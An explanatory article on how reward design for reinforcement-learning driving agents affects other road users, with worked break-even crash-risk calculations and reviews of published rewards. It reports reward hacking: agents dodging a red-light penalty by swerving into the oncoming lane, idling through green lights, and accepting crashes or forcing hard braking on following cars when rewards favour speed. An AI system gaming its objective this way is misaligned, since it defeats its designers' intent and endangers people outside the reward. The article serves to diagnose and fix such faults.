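# How reinforcement learning driving agents rewarded for progress affect other road users

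## What are these driving agents, and how are they trained?

A driving agent is a computer program that controls a vehicle. At short, regular intervals, it receives the state of the road and outputs a command, such as a steering angle or a lane change. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce such a program. Designers write a formula that scores what happens on the road, let the agent drive, and use a learning algorithm to adjust the agent so that its score rises. They do not write driving rules or need recordings of good drivers. Nearly all of the learning happens in simulators because an untrained agent crashes constantly.

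Some researchers nonetheless want to use these agents on real streets. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, because they eventually want to run one in a real vehicle there. Researchers call the vehicle that the agent drives the ego vehicle. Other road users, simulated or real, have to cope with the way the agent has learned to drive.

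### One agent on a highway

The simplest example comes from highway-env, a small open-source simulator that shows a motorway from above, with cars drawn as rectangles. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the agent in the standard task drives one car, the ego vehicle, on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles, and makes one decision a second for 40 seconds. Each run is called an episode and ends early if there is a crash.

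*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of this task that runs faster. Each second, the agent receives the position and speed of its own vehicle and of the four closest vehicles ahead, so it does not observe a car well behind it. It then picks one of five actions: left, right, faster, slower, or no change. The policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action.

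The agent receives a reward, a single number, after each action. A collision subtracts 1. Speed adds an amount that rises linearly from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s, and being in the rightmost lane adds 0.1. The speed term is an example of a progress reward, the part of a reward given for speed, distance or completing a route. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of its future rewards. Driving in the rightmost lane for 40 seconds yields a total of 20 at 30 m/s and 4 at 20 m/s, before an optional rescaling.

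Most training also discounts future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per second, a reward 40 seconds away keeps about two-thirds of its weight. With a factor of 0.9, it keeps about 1.5% and has little effect on how the agent learns to drive.

The policy starts out close to random and improves through large-scale trial and error. In a training run that Rachum and colleagues describe, the agent spent its first million steps learning two crude ways to avoid collisions, slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it kept right more often and its survival rate had reached 0.85. It then learned to speed up, which led to more crashes, but the reward it gained from the extra speed was greater than the reward it lost through the extra crashes.

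The algorithm in that run, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), works in rounds. In each round, the agent drives a batch of steps, and the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted from that situation. It then makes actions that beat the prediction more probable and the others less probable, but limits how far the policy can shift in one round. PPO is model-free, meaning it learns from experience without building an explicit model of how the traffic will develop. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) found model-free methods in more than 80% of roughly 100 papers that used one popular simulator.

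The reward formula rarely matches exactly what its designers want. They want good driving, which is hard to measure, so they score speed and crashes, which a simulator can measure exactly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this kind of substitute a proxy reward. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

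The simulator used to train the Tartu agents represents a red light as a line on the road, and an agent receives a penalty for crossing the line while it is red. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so an agent can avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by hand and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. In the rest, the light changed after the vehicle had crossed the line but before it was fully in the junction. The test counted this as a violation, but the training penalty did not apply.

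### Who drives the other vehicles?

An agent learns from the traffic around it, so it matters a good deal who is driving that traffic. In highway-env the other cars follow two formulas from traffic research. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets their acceleration. In words, it amounts to going as fast as you want and slowing down when you get close to the car in front. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives it as

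acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d\*/d)²]

where a is the car's normal acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, d the gap to the car in front and d\* the gap the driver would like. The exponent δ is usually about 4. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. When the gap is too short the last term dominates, the result turns negative and the car brakes. The wanted gap d\* is a fixed minimum distance plus an allowance that grows with speed, and it grows further if the car is closing on the one ahead.

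The second formula, MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change"), determines when a car changes lane. The change must not force the car that would end up behind the lane-changer to brake harder than a set limit. It must also bring a large enough gain in acceleration, counting the driver's own gain plus the effect on the cars behind, which is weighted by a politeness factor.

The scripted cars in highway-env check how a lane change would affect the driver behind, but the trained agent doesn't have to. If it chooses "left", the car it controls goes left. Rachum and colleagues identified several moments in training when choosing "left" or "right" led to a crash two steps later.

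CARLA, the simulator that Delavari and colleagues surveyed, is far more elaborate, with 3D towns, buildings, weather, pedestrians and camera images. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA* with two towns, which had 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road. Other vehicles again follow rules. In the version described on CARLA's *Traffic Manager* page, they choose a direction at random at each junction, aim for 70% of the speed limit by default, and brake when their projected path overlaps another vehicle's. They don't follow real traffic's priority rules at junctions. For example, a car already on a roundabout may give way to one trying to enter. The agent therefore learns among traffic that is slow and rather accommodating, though users can make individual cars reckless or script encounters with a companion tool.

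Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) built *Flow* on top of the traffic simulator SUMO. It focuses more on road networks and traffic jams than on the view from one car. Its basic experiment puts 22 cars on a circular track, where the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls 21 of them and a learned policy controls the other. Unusually, the reward combines the average speed of all the vehicles with a penalty on acceleration, so the policy is rewarded directly for other drivers' progress.

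To run faster, the newest simulators represent the road as lines and boxes instead of camera images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their CARLA agent for 10 million steps, about 12 days of continuous driving. *PufferDrive 2.0*, released by Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues in December 2025, runs 300,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor and would complete 10 million in about half a minute. One of the Tartu agents trained in a modified PufferDrive for the equivalent of 630 years of driving.

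Many of these simulators take their scenes from real roads. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 250 hours of driving that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded and cut into nine-second pieces. The first second of each piece sets the scene. After that, the simulator can move the other cars by log replay, in which they repeat their recorded trajectories and cannot react if the ego vehicle does something the original driver did not. It can also use reactive traffic, which responds to the ego vehicle. In Waymax, reactive cars keep to their recorded paths but use IDM to adjust their speed.

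Fu and colleagues trained one agent among IDM cars and another among replayed cars, with a reward that penalised only crashes and leaving the road. When tested in replayed traffic, the agent trained among IDM cars crashed in about 25% of episodes and the other in about 9%. Among IDM cars, the first agent crashed in only 6.5% of episodes. They attribute this to IDM cars stopping to avoid collisions, which gives the agent less need to learn to avoid them itself. The crash rates fit that explanation well, but they do not measure how hard the IDM cars braked.

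PufferDrive allows replayed cars, but its main use is self-play, in which copies of the agent drive the other vehicles. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how this is usually arranged, with a single policy controlling up to 64 road users in a scene, each acting on its own observations. The road users therefore improve together and have roughly the same habits. To vary their behaviour, Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated driver its own randomly drawn reward weights, so that some avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. Self-play can produce very competent drivers. Sisask and colleagues report that agents from a system named Gigaflow covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road.

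### Measuring what happens to the others

A crash count misses most of what one driver can do to another. Traffic researchers have finer measures.

Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a 20 m gap has a headway of 0.67 seconds, which is tailgating by most standards. The scripted drivers in highway-env are programmed to aim for a gap of 1.5 seconds plus a fixed distance. Some papers, including Flow, use "headway" for the distance in metres.

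Time to collision divides the same gap by the speed at which it is closing. If the car in front is 5 m/s slower, a 20 m gap will close in 4 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is not closing, so time to collision is undefined however close they are. A car that tailgates at a matched speed can therefore look safe by this measure even though its headway is dangerously short.

A near-miss is an encounter without contact in which the time to collision, or the distance, falls below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the case above is not a near-miss. It would be one if the gap shrank to 8 m at the same closing speed, because the time to collision would then be 1.6 seconds. Near-miss counts from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same threshold.

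Induced braking is the deceleration that the ego vehicle's manoeuvre forces on another road user. IDM can be used to estimate its size. Wu and colleagues list typical settings of a 2 m minimum gap, a 1 second time gap and a normal acceleration of 1 m/s². With these settings, a driver travelling at a preferred speed of 30 m/s wants a gap of 32 m. If the ego vehicle cuts in 20 m ahead at the same speed, the formula has the driver brake at about 2.6 m/s². There is no collision, and time to collision does not register the disturbance because the gap is not closing.

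Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is a common measure of discomfort. If a car goes from steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² within half a second, its average jerk is 6 m/s³ in magnitude, and the people inside lurch forward. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide* lists a small "jerk penalty", but the formula as written multiplies a constant by the change in speed over time, so it penalizes acceleration rather than jerk.

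Except for Flow's, the rewards above depend almost entirely on the ego vehicle. Highway-env rewards its speed and lane and penalizes its crashes. The 2017 CARLA agent was rewarded for speed and distance towards the goal, and penalized for collision damage and for overlapping the pavement or the opposite lane. PufferDrive's standard reward covers reaching a goal, hitting a vehicle and leaving the road, and includes the small penalty on the agent's own motion. In the cut-in just described, the ego vehicle keeps its speed and hits nothing, and none of these rewards has a term for the braking behind it.

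## Why can rough driving around others pay under a reward for speed?

Designers reward speed because an agent that only loses points for crashing learns to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several driving rewards, found that agents trained without any positive reward for driving ended up at close to zero speed. Rewarding an agent just for moving may not be enough. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version of a highway reward that gave the agent points for every second at a positive speed. The agent learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously, so the designers rewarded high speed instead.

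A reward that adds points for speed and subtracts them for a crash sets how much extra speed makes up for a crash, even if nobody has calculated it. For highway-env, the calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The price of a crash

Rachum and colleagues' reward subtracts 1 point for a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind slower traffic at 22 m/s, earning 0.08 points per second, with N seconds left in the episode. (Their simulator lets the agent aim only for 20, 25 or 30 m/s, so 22 is best read as an average.) A risky cut-in would let it drive at 30 m/s and earn 0.4 points per second. For simplicity, assume that any crash happens at once and ends the episode, and ignore discounting and the lane bonus.

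Staying behind earns 0.08N. Cutting in earns 0.4N if it works and −1 if it doesn't, so with a crash probability of p the expected return is

(1 − p) × 0.4N − p

The two choices are worth the same when

p = 0.32N / (0.4N + 1)

With 20 seconds left, this comes to 6.4/9, or 71%, so the agent would score more on average by cutting in than by staying behind, even if two out of three such cut-ins ended in a crash.

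That figure assumes the agent has only one chance to go, but usually it could wait for a better gap. If a perfectly safe gap would open one second later, waiting for it would bring a return of 7.68, while going now would bring an expected return of 8 − 9p. Going now is still better under this reward if the crash risk p is below about 3.6%. A driver who took a 3.6% risk each time to save a second would crash about once in every 28 attempts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use such break-even points in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* to check published rewards against the risks people accept.

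Twenty seconds is a reasonable horizon, even for a much longer drive. The training program that comes with HighJax, the simulator Rachum and colleagues built, discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step by default. At that rate, an endless steady reward is worth 20 times its value per step.

### What adding a constant does

By default, highway-env rescales this reward before giving it to the agent, adding 1 and dividing by 1.5 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Rachum and colleagues report the same rescaled version for benchmarking. The agent then receives 0.72 per second at 22 m/s, 0.93 at 30 m/s, and 0 for a crash. Staying behind is worth 0.72N and cutting in is worth (1 − p) × 0.93N. N cancels out, so the break-even crash probability is about 23% however much time is left.

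| Seconds left | Break-even crash risk, original reward | Break-even crash risk, rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 53% | 23% |
| 20 | 71% | 23% |
| 40 | 75% | 23% |

Dividing the reward by 1.5 does not affect the agent's choice, but adding the constant does, because a crash ends the episode and the agent earns zero from then on. On the original scale, a car driving at 20 m/s in the left lane also earns zero, so after the one-point penalty, a crash is no worse than driving slowly. On the new scale, zero is the reward for a crash, so the agent in effect receives the crash penalty again for every second it loses. Surviving now earns points, and the crash risk worth taking to save one second falls from 3.6% to 1.1%.

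The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page justifies the rescaling partly by saying that shifting a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true if every episode lasts equally long or if none ever ends, but not if the agent can end an episode by crashing. The same page forbids negative rewards for this reason, since an agent might cause a collision to avoid receiving more of them.

Subtracting 0.4 from the reward instead of adding 1 would give an agent 0 for driving at 30 m/s, −0.32 per second for driving at 22 m/s, and −1.4 for a crash. Twenty seconds behind a slow car at 22 m/s would total −6.4, so an agent that couldn't pass would score higher by crashing on purpose.

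The same problem occurs in other simulated control tasks. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted it for a pendulum that an algorithm must balance upright. When every step had a negative reward and failure ended the episode, failing early became a locally best strategy. The usual remedies are a bonus for each step survived or an extra penalty for ending the episode. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used the effect deliberately in an aircraft landing task by giving only negative rewards. The end of an episode generally means success in that task, whereas an early end on highway-env's motorway means a crash.

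Two research groups can therefore both report using the highway-env reward but have trained agents that take very different amounts of risk. A reader has to know whether the rescaling was on, what ended an episode, and how heavily the algorithm discounted future rewards.

### The driver behind

These sums count only crashes that involve the ego vehicle. Suppose the cut-in succeeds and the ego vehicle, still at 22 m/s, pulls in 15 m ahead of a car cruising at 25 m/s. With the settings in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, the IDM formula gives a braking rate of more than 24 m/s² for the follower. The simulator caps this at 6 m/s², which is still close to an emergency stop.

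The agent gets the same reward as it would have if the lane behind it had been empty. If the follower braked so hard that a third car ran into it, the agent would lose no reward. In a faster variant of the task, the Farama Foundation's code does not check whether the scripted cars hit each other.

The follower's braking protects the agent's score. If the follower ran into the ego vehicle, the simulator would count it as a crash, and the agent would lose a point and any reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. Braking at 6 m/s², the follower removes the 3 m/s difference in speed in half a second and closes less than a metre of the gap. So p, the chance of a crash, can be low because the follower brakes, and a low p raises the expected reward from tight cut-ins.

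A scripted car would not have made this manoeuvre, because it cannot force a new follower to brake harder than 2 m/s². At these two speeds, it would have waited for a gap of about 65 m. The scripted cars are not especially considerate, since their politeness factor is zero and they ignore any braking below the limit. They are set to keep long gaps, and a human follower might brake less than the formula predicts, but a 15 m gap at 25 m/s leaves the follower a time headway of only 0.6 seconds.

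The agent also observes only vehicles ahead or alongside, so it lacks the information it would need to spare the follower. The Farama Foundation's code has an option to include vehicles behind, but it is off by default. The agent's observation is therefore the same whether the follower is 15 m back or absent.

The highway-env reward deliberately omits the distance to the car ahead. The agent was expected to learn to keep its distance because that car could brake at any time. This is reasonable up to a point, since the agent is penalised if it hits the car ahead. But the penalty only gives it a reason to keep the distance that its own crash risk justifies, not the distance that would make the driver in front comfortable.

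Braking late also earns points. When the agent approaches a car doing 22 m/s while driving at 30 m/s, each second it delays braking earns an extra 0.32 points and shrinks the gap by 8 m. If the cars ahead rarely brake hard in training, the agent can learn to get very close behind them. This is an inference from the reward. Rachum and colleagues suggest a measure of tailgating but do not report it for their agent, and they did not measure how hard the cars behind it braked.

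### Learning to accept crashes

They measured collisions and found that their agent learned to survive before it learned to speed up. From about four million training steps on, it crashed more often but gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes.

Early in training, an agent that crashes almost every time gains most by learning to survive, and slowing down is the easiest way to do that. Once crashes are rare, it can gain much more from driving faster than from avoiding the few that remain. In the right lane, the agent earns 0.1 per second at 20 m/s and 0.5 per second at 30 m/s. With the original reward and a discount factor of 0.95, a car at 30 m/s with a 12% chance of crashing each second would earn the same return as a car at 20 m/s that never crashed. A capable agent can keep its speed up while crashing far less often than that, so it earns more by driving fast.

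Discounting also weakens the incentive to avoid crashes. The HighJax page's command for a similar run allows episodes of 400 steps, ten times the default. An agent that crashes early in such an episode can lose more than six minutes of driving. But a reward a minute away is discounted to about 5% of its value, so most of that loss barely affects what the agent learns.

Rachum and colleagues present this as a simplified analysis of one example run, in which they deliberately limited how far the policy could change in each round. They did not retrain the agent with a heavier collision penalty to see whether the later crashes would stop. Still, a merely clumsy agent should crash less as it improves, and this one began to crash more.

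### Three causes of harm

The follower's hard braking is a missing attribute, an outcome that people care about but the reward does not measure, so the agent has no incentive to avoid it. A larger collision penalty would help the follower only indirectly, by discouraging the agent from using tight gaps that could end in a crash. If the agent became skilful enough to use those gaps without crashing, the larger penalty would no longer help the follower. Designers have to include the braking in the reward for the agent to take it into account.

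The reward penalizes crashes, but too lightly. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to predict an agent's failures, used a collision penalty of 10 on a similar highway task. With 20 seconds left, that penalty would lower the break-even risk from 71% to 36% on the original scale. With the rescaling, which the study also used, the break-even risk would fall from 23% to 3%.

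Simply raising the penalty can make agents too cautious. *DriveMind* reports that one reward with large safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly conservative driving. A low weight also does not always make agents perform worse. Pan and colleagues deliberately gave too little weight to parts of several rewards, then scored the agents on the intended reward. In their traffic simulations, underpenalising lane changes lowered the agents' scores, but underpenalising acceleration did not.

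The agent may also be unable to observe the harm. Suppose a designer added a penalty to the highway-env reward for making other cars brake, but left the observation unchanged. The agent would lose points after some lane changes and not others, with little information to tell them apart. Its best response would be to change lanes less often, even when the road behind was clear. Showing it the cars behind without adding the penalty would not help much, because the reward would give it a reason to avoid being hit by those cars but no reason to avoid making them brake.

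### Is it the reward or the training?

Rough driving may instead happen because the agent has not learned its task very well. In the Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer writes that a simple network fed with a list of nearby vehicles tends to produce "reasonable but sub-optimal policies". One possible reason is that the network's output depends on the order of the list, so it treats a familiar scene as new when the same cars appear in a different order. Such an agent could cut in on someone because it has misjudged the situation, even if the reward favours waiting.

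A crash count alone does not show whether an agent was poorly trained or learned that fast, risky driving scores about as well as slower driving without crashes. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained their agent for only 70,000 steps, and 222 of a sample of 4,000 episodes ended in a collision. Too little training may explain those crashes, but the reward could too. On their rescaled reward, ignoring the lane bonus, a car that held 20 m/s for all 30 steps of an episode would earn about 28.6 points, and a car that drove at 30 m/s and survived for 29 steps would earn about 28.7. Their agent averaged 29 steps without a collision, but they do not give its speed, so either explanation is possible.

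Andrew Ng proposed a better test in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a Stanford lecture about debugging learning algorithms. His example is a helicopter controller that was trained in a simulator and flies worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in the simulator but badly outside, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, Ng compares how the human pilot and the controller score on the objective used in training. If the human scores better, the algorithm has failed to optimise the objective. If the controller scores at least as well, the objective is wrong.

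The same test would work on the highway. Researchers could replace the trained agent with a considerate driver, such as a scripted car programmed not to force hard braking, and run it through the same traffic. They could then compare the two drivers' average returns, using the discount factor, rescaling and rules for ending an episode from training. In the worked example, with the original reward and 20 seconds left, a driver who stays behind earns 1.6, while one who cuts in with a 10% risk of crashing earns 7.1 on average. If the trained agent's average return were similarly higher than the considerate driver's, more training would be unlikely to make the agent more considerate.

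If the considerate driver earned a higher return than the agent, the result would be harder to interpret. It would show that the agent had missed a better policy, but not that the reward was sound, because a still better policy might be rougher than either. It would then make sense to keep training the agent and track both its return and how hard the cars around it brake. Pan and colleagues did a similar comparison in an Atari game with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. At first, the score they trained on and the score they cared about rose together, but with more training the first kept rising while the second fell. If a driving agent's return and its treatment of others both improve with more training, poor training was at least part of the problem. If its return rises while the cars around it have to brake harder, the reward is more likely the cause.

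## What have published driving rewards left out?

Highway-env is one small simulator, and its reward might be unusual. To see how common such problems were, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. Most of the rewards failed the main tests in their audit, which first appeared in 2021 and came out in a journal in 2023.

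Of the ten papers studied in detail, only one fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and what ended an episode. Filling the gaps in the other nine took a lot of correspondence with their authors.

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. Four identify definite faults: a reward that ranks drives differently from how people do, one that favours driving with more crash risk than people would accept, one with a loophole an agent can learn to exploit, and one that uses unsafe "shaping". Shaping means giving points for behaviour that designers think leads to good driving, instead of for good results. The other four identify warning signs: leaving out an outcome that matters, counting the same outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely.

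Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and some of it could affect other road users. One reward subtracted points for changing lanes, which would discourage an agent from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Another, from Min, Kim and Huh (2019), added 0.5 points for overtaking a vehicle and subtracted 0.25 for a lane change. An agent could therefore gain 0.25 points by changing lanes to overtake a vehicle, even if this saved no time.

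### Crashing halfway or staying parked

In one check, Knox and colleagues compare a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They assume that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the returns for both drives under nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

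The reward for the original CARLA agent, one of the seven, gives one point for each metre of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Its total is 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for finishing. The collision penalty is equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The main incentive to avoid a crash is that it ends the episode, so the agent can't earn points for the other 500 metres.

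An agent trained on such a reward would score more by driving than by staying off the road, even if it were certain to crash on every trip.

### How many crashes are acceptable?

The two remaining rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated their break-even points, with staying parked as the safe choice. If G is the return and q is the probability of finishing the drive, the break-even point is where

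G(parked) = q × G(finished) + (1 − q) × G(crashed)

Suppose a parked car scores −5, a finished drive 10 and a crash −10. Then q is 0.25, so driving is worth it as long as at least one trip in four succeeds. To compare this with human drivers, they convert it into distance:

km per crash = (q / (1 − q) + 0.5) × route length

The 0.5 is there because the car covers half the route before it crashes. In the example, with a 1 km route, the break-even point is 0.83 km per crash.

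One of the two real cases is a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing junctions. It subtracts 10 points for a collision, adds 1 for getting across and subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1, crossing in four seconds scores 0.8, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. Crossing and waiting score the same on average when q, the chance of crossing without a crash, is 9.1/10.9, or 83%. Crossing scores better than waiting even if almost one attempt in six ends in a crash, which on a 20 m crossing is about one crash for every 110 m driven.

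The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, whose crash penalty rises with the square of the car's speed. It breaks even at about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. A driver could crash 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still break even under the LeTS-Drive reward.

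These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths or speeds that many papers did not give. The LeTS-Drive task covers only about 40 m, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say should not be held to road standards. But even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap. The figures are the crash rates that would be acceptable under the rewards, and the trained agents may have crashed much less often.

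One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that a beginner, which crashes on most trips, would learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that a penalty mild enough to keep a beginner moving will be too mild once the agent can drive. They suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or raising a small penalty to its proper level as the agent improves. This seems a good answer in principle, but they did not test it.

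### The people outside the car

Even a large crash penalty would leave out most of what other people experience. Knox and colleagues list who a drive can affect: people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, the authority that builds and maintains the roads, and society as a whole, through pollution and climate change.

Published driving rewards have left out the passenger's experience. An agent rewarded only for progress can accelerate hard and jerk the car about without penalty. A passenger can also be frightened when a driver brakes later than expected, even if the driver saw the hazard all along. A person in the car ahead who sees the late braking in the mirror would have at least as much reason to be frightened.

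Their appendix lists all ten rewards, which include little about other people beyond collisions. Two penalise driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. One gives points for distance from the nearest vehicle, up to 20 m, and another lowers the target speed when there is an obstacle. None applies a penalty when another driver has to brake.

The simplest remedy is to add the missing outcomes to the reward, but someone has to decide how much each one matters. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, so that the reward becomes the expected net gain or loss to everyone affected. US transport officials already do something similar for deaths, using a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020, but putting a value on being cut off on the motorway would take more work.

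### What trial and error can miss

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they audited, such as an agent that circles forever to collect progress points. The closest case was the racing agent, whose reward favoured the middle of the track, so it stayed there and missed the best racing line.

Designers had probably already removed the worst loopholes by trial and error. Designers described how they had chosen the rewards in eight papers, and the process was much the same each time. They picked some terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied.

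Tuning a reward by watching the agent drive probably works well for obvious failures. It is less likely to catch hard braking by the cars behind, because a designer watching the ego vehicle may never look at them. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers tune rewards using short training runs and then train the final agent for longer, which gives it more time to find a loophole that earlier agents missed.

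They suggest a more careful test, which edits a recorded drive as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and then compares the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For a cut-in, the edited drive would have the ego vehicle wait for a larger gap. The test requires a full description of the reward but no retraining.

### What later rewards include

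The papers in the audit date from 2020 or earlier. The CARLA review by Delavari and colleagues covers more papers, and more recent ones, and lists which papers used each kind of reward term. The totals below come from counting the papers in those lists.

| Term in the reward | Papers, out of about 100 |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 72 |
| Speed control | 59 |
| Any comfort term (steering, braking or jerk) | 28 |
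| Jerk | 4 |
| Distance, time to collision or near-misses | About 10 |
| Braking or delay forced on others | None named |

Most of the 28 papers with a comfort term penalised large or abrupt steering, which affects the ego vehicle's passengers far more than anyone else. The ten or so with a distance or near-miss term did more for other road users. One penalised entering a buffer zone around pedestrians. Another scored the time between the ego vehicle leaving a shared stretch of road and the next vehicle reaching it, which comes closest to measuring the effect on that vehicle's driver.

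The totals depend on how Delavari and colleagues classified each reward, and a paper may have used a term they did not list. They also excluded research that trains several agents together, where designers may have more reason to consider other drivers. Still, collision terms were about seven times as common as terms for driving too close.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort reward terms into four categories: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. In the simplest safety term, a crash costs a fixed number of points and everything else costs nothing. A drive full of near-misses then gets the same safety score as a careful one. They recommend adding a penalty that applies before any contact, such as

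penalty = f(time to collision) if time to collision is below a threshold, otherwise 0

where f can be a constant or can grow as the time gets shorter. They consider time to collision a better sign of danger than time headway, because a short headway doesn't always call for an immediate response. But this penalty would miss tailgating at a matched speed, so a reward would need a headway term as well.

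Nine of the papers in the review had no comfort term, and only one paper treated headway as part of comfort. Progress nearly always meant the ego vehicle's progress, and three papers added points for overtaking. None of the four categories has an obvious place for another driver's delay or discomfort.

Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise how designers combine the terms. Many simply add them, which sets no priority when terms such as safety and progress conflict. Others choose weights by hand, with little to guide them, and use the same weights whatever the road or the weather. The reviewed rewards also ignore fuel and other running costs. They think some of the eight checks are impractical to carry out by hand. Looking for every way a reward might encourage bad driving is a huge job because the road can present so many situations.

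### The case for fewer terms

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues that driving rewards should have fewer terms, although these criticisms might suggest adding more. Its reason is that every extra term can give the agent another way to score well without driving well.

The main example is the reward used to train Roach, a well-known CARLA agent. It gives points for matching a target speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at each moment. At a red light the target speed is zero, so an agent earns all the points for speed by standing still. CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, and some agents learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

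The CaRL reward is built around a single quantity, route completion:

reward = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the agent covers in one time step, so it adds up to 100 over a whole route. Each p is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the reward when the agent breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A more serious violation, such as colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, ends the episode, and the agent loses any further reward from the route. T is an extra penalty of one point for colliding or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

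The simpler reward did worse at first. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with the Roach reward using CARLA's driving score, which starts from the percentage of the route completed and falls with each infraction. With the usual training settings, agents trained on the Roach reward averaged 34 and those trained on the simpler one averaged 21. When each policy update used four times as much data, the Roach agents' score fell to 2, while the other agents' score rose to 38. Larger updates make it practical to run many simulators in parallel, so the team could train for 300 million steps, 30 times as many as before.

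The resulting agent, also called CaRL, scored 64. In the same tests, Roach scored 22 and Think2Drive, another reinforcement learning agent, scored 7. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 73, helped by advance information about the test scenarios. Much of CaRL's lead over Roach came from the extra training, but the simpler reward made that training possible. CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, which is a large benefit to other road users. It hit them twice as often as PDM-Lite.

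The CaRL reward still fails the parked-car test. A car that crashes halfway through its route earns 50 points and loses 1, for a total of 49, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that an agent early in training would not lose points for trying to drive.

Discounting makes the agent hurry, even though the reward contains no bonus for arriving sooner. CaRL's discount factor is 0.99 and it acts ten times a second in training, so a point loses half its value if it comes seven seconds later. A car moving steadily along a 1 km training route at 16.4 km/h, CaRL's average speed in tests, has about 4.6 points of discounted reward ahead of it. A crash would lose it those points plus one more, or 5.6 in all, while stopping for one second would lose it about 0.44. The agent would score more by taking a crash risk of up to about 8% than by stopping for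 a second. This is a rough calculation from the reward, and CaRL may not take such risks in practice.

### What CaRL does about comfort and other vehicles

CaRL's reward does penalize some near-misses. At each step, the simulator projects every vehicle one second forward at its current speed. If the ego vehicle would overlap with another, the agent's reward halves. The projection includes vehicles behind, and the agent can see 50 m back, compared with 8 m for Roach. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid some dangerous cut-ins and the information to do so.

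But one second is very short. In the earlier cut-in at 15 m, the follower would take five seconds to reach the ego vehicle, so the penalty would not apply no matter how hard the follower had to brake.

Once the penalty starts, it continues for 500 time steps in CARLA, or 50 seconds of training. Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, a simulator that uses 15-second scenes from real traffic. There, the penalty lasts until the scene ends, so a second near-miss in the same scene adds nothing to it.

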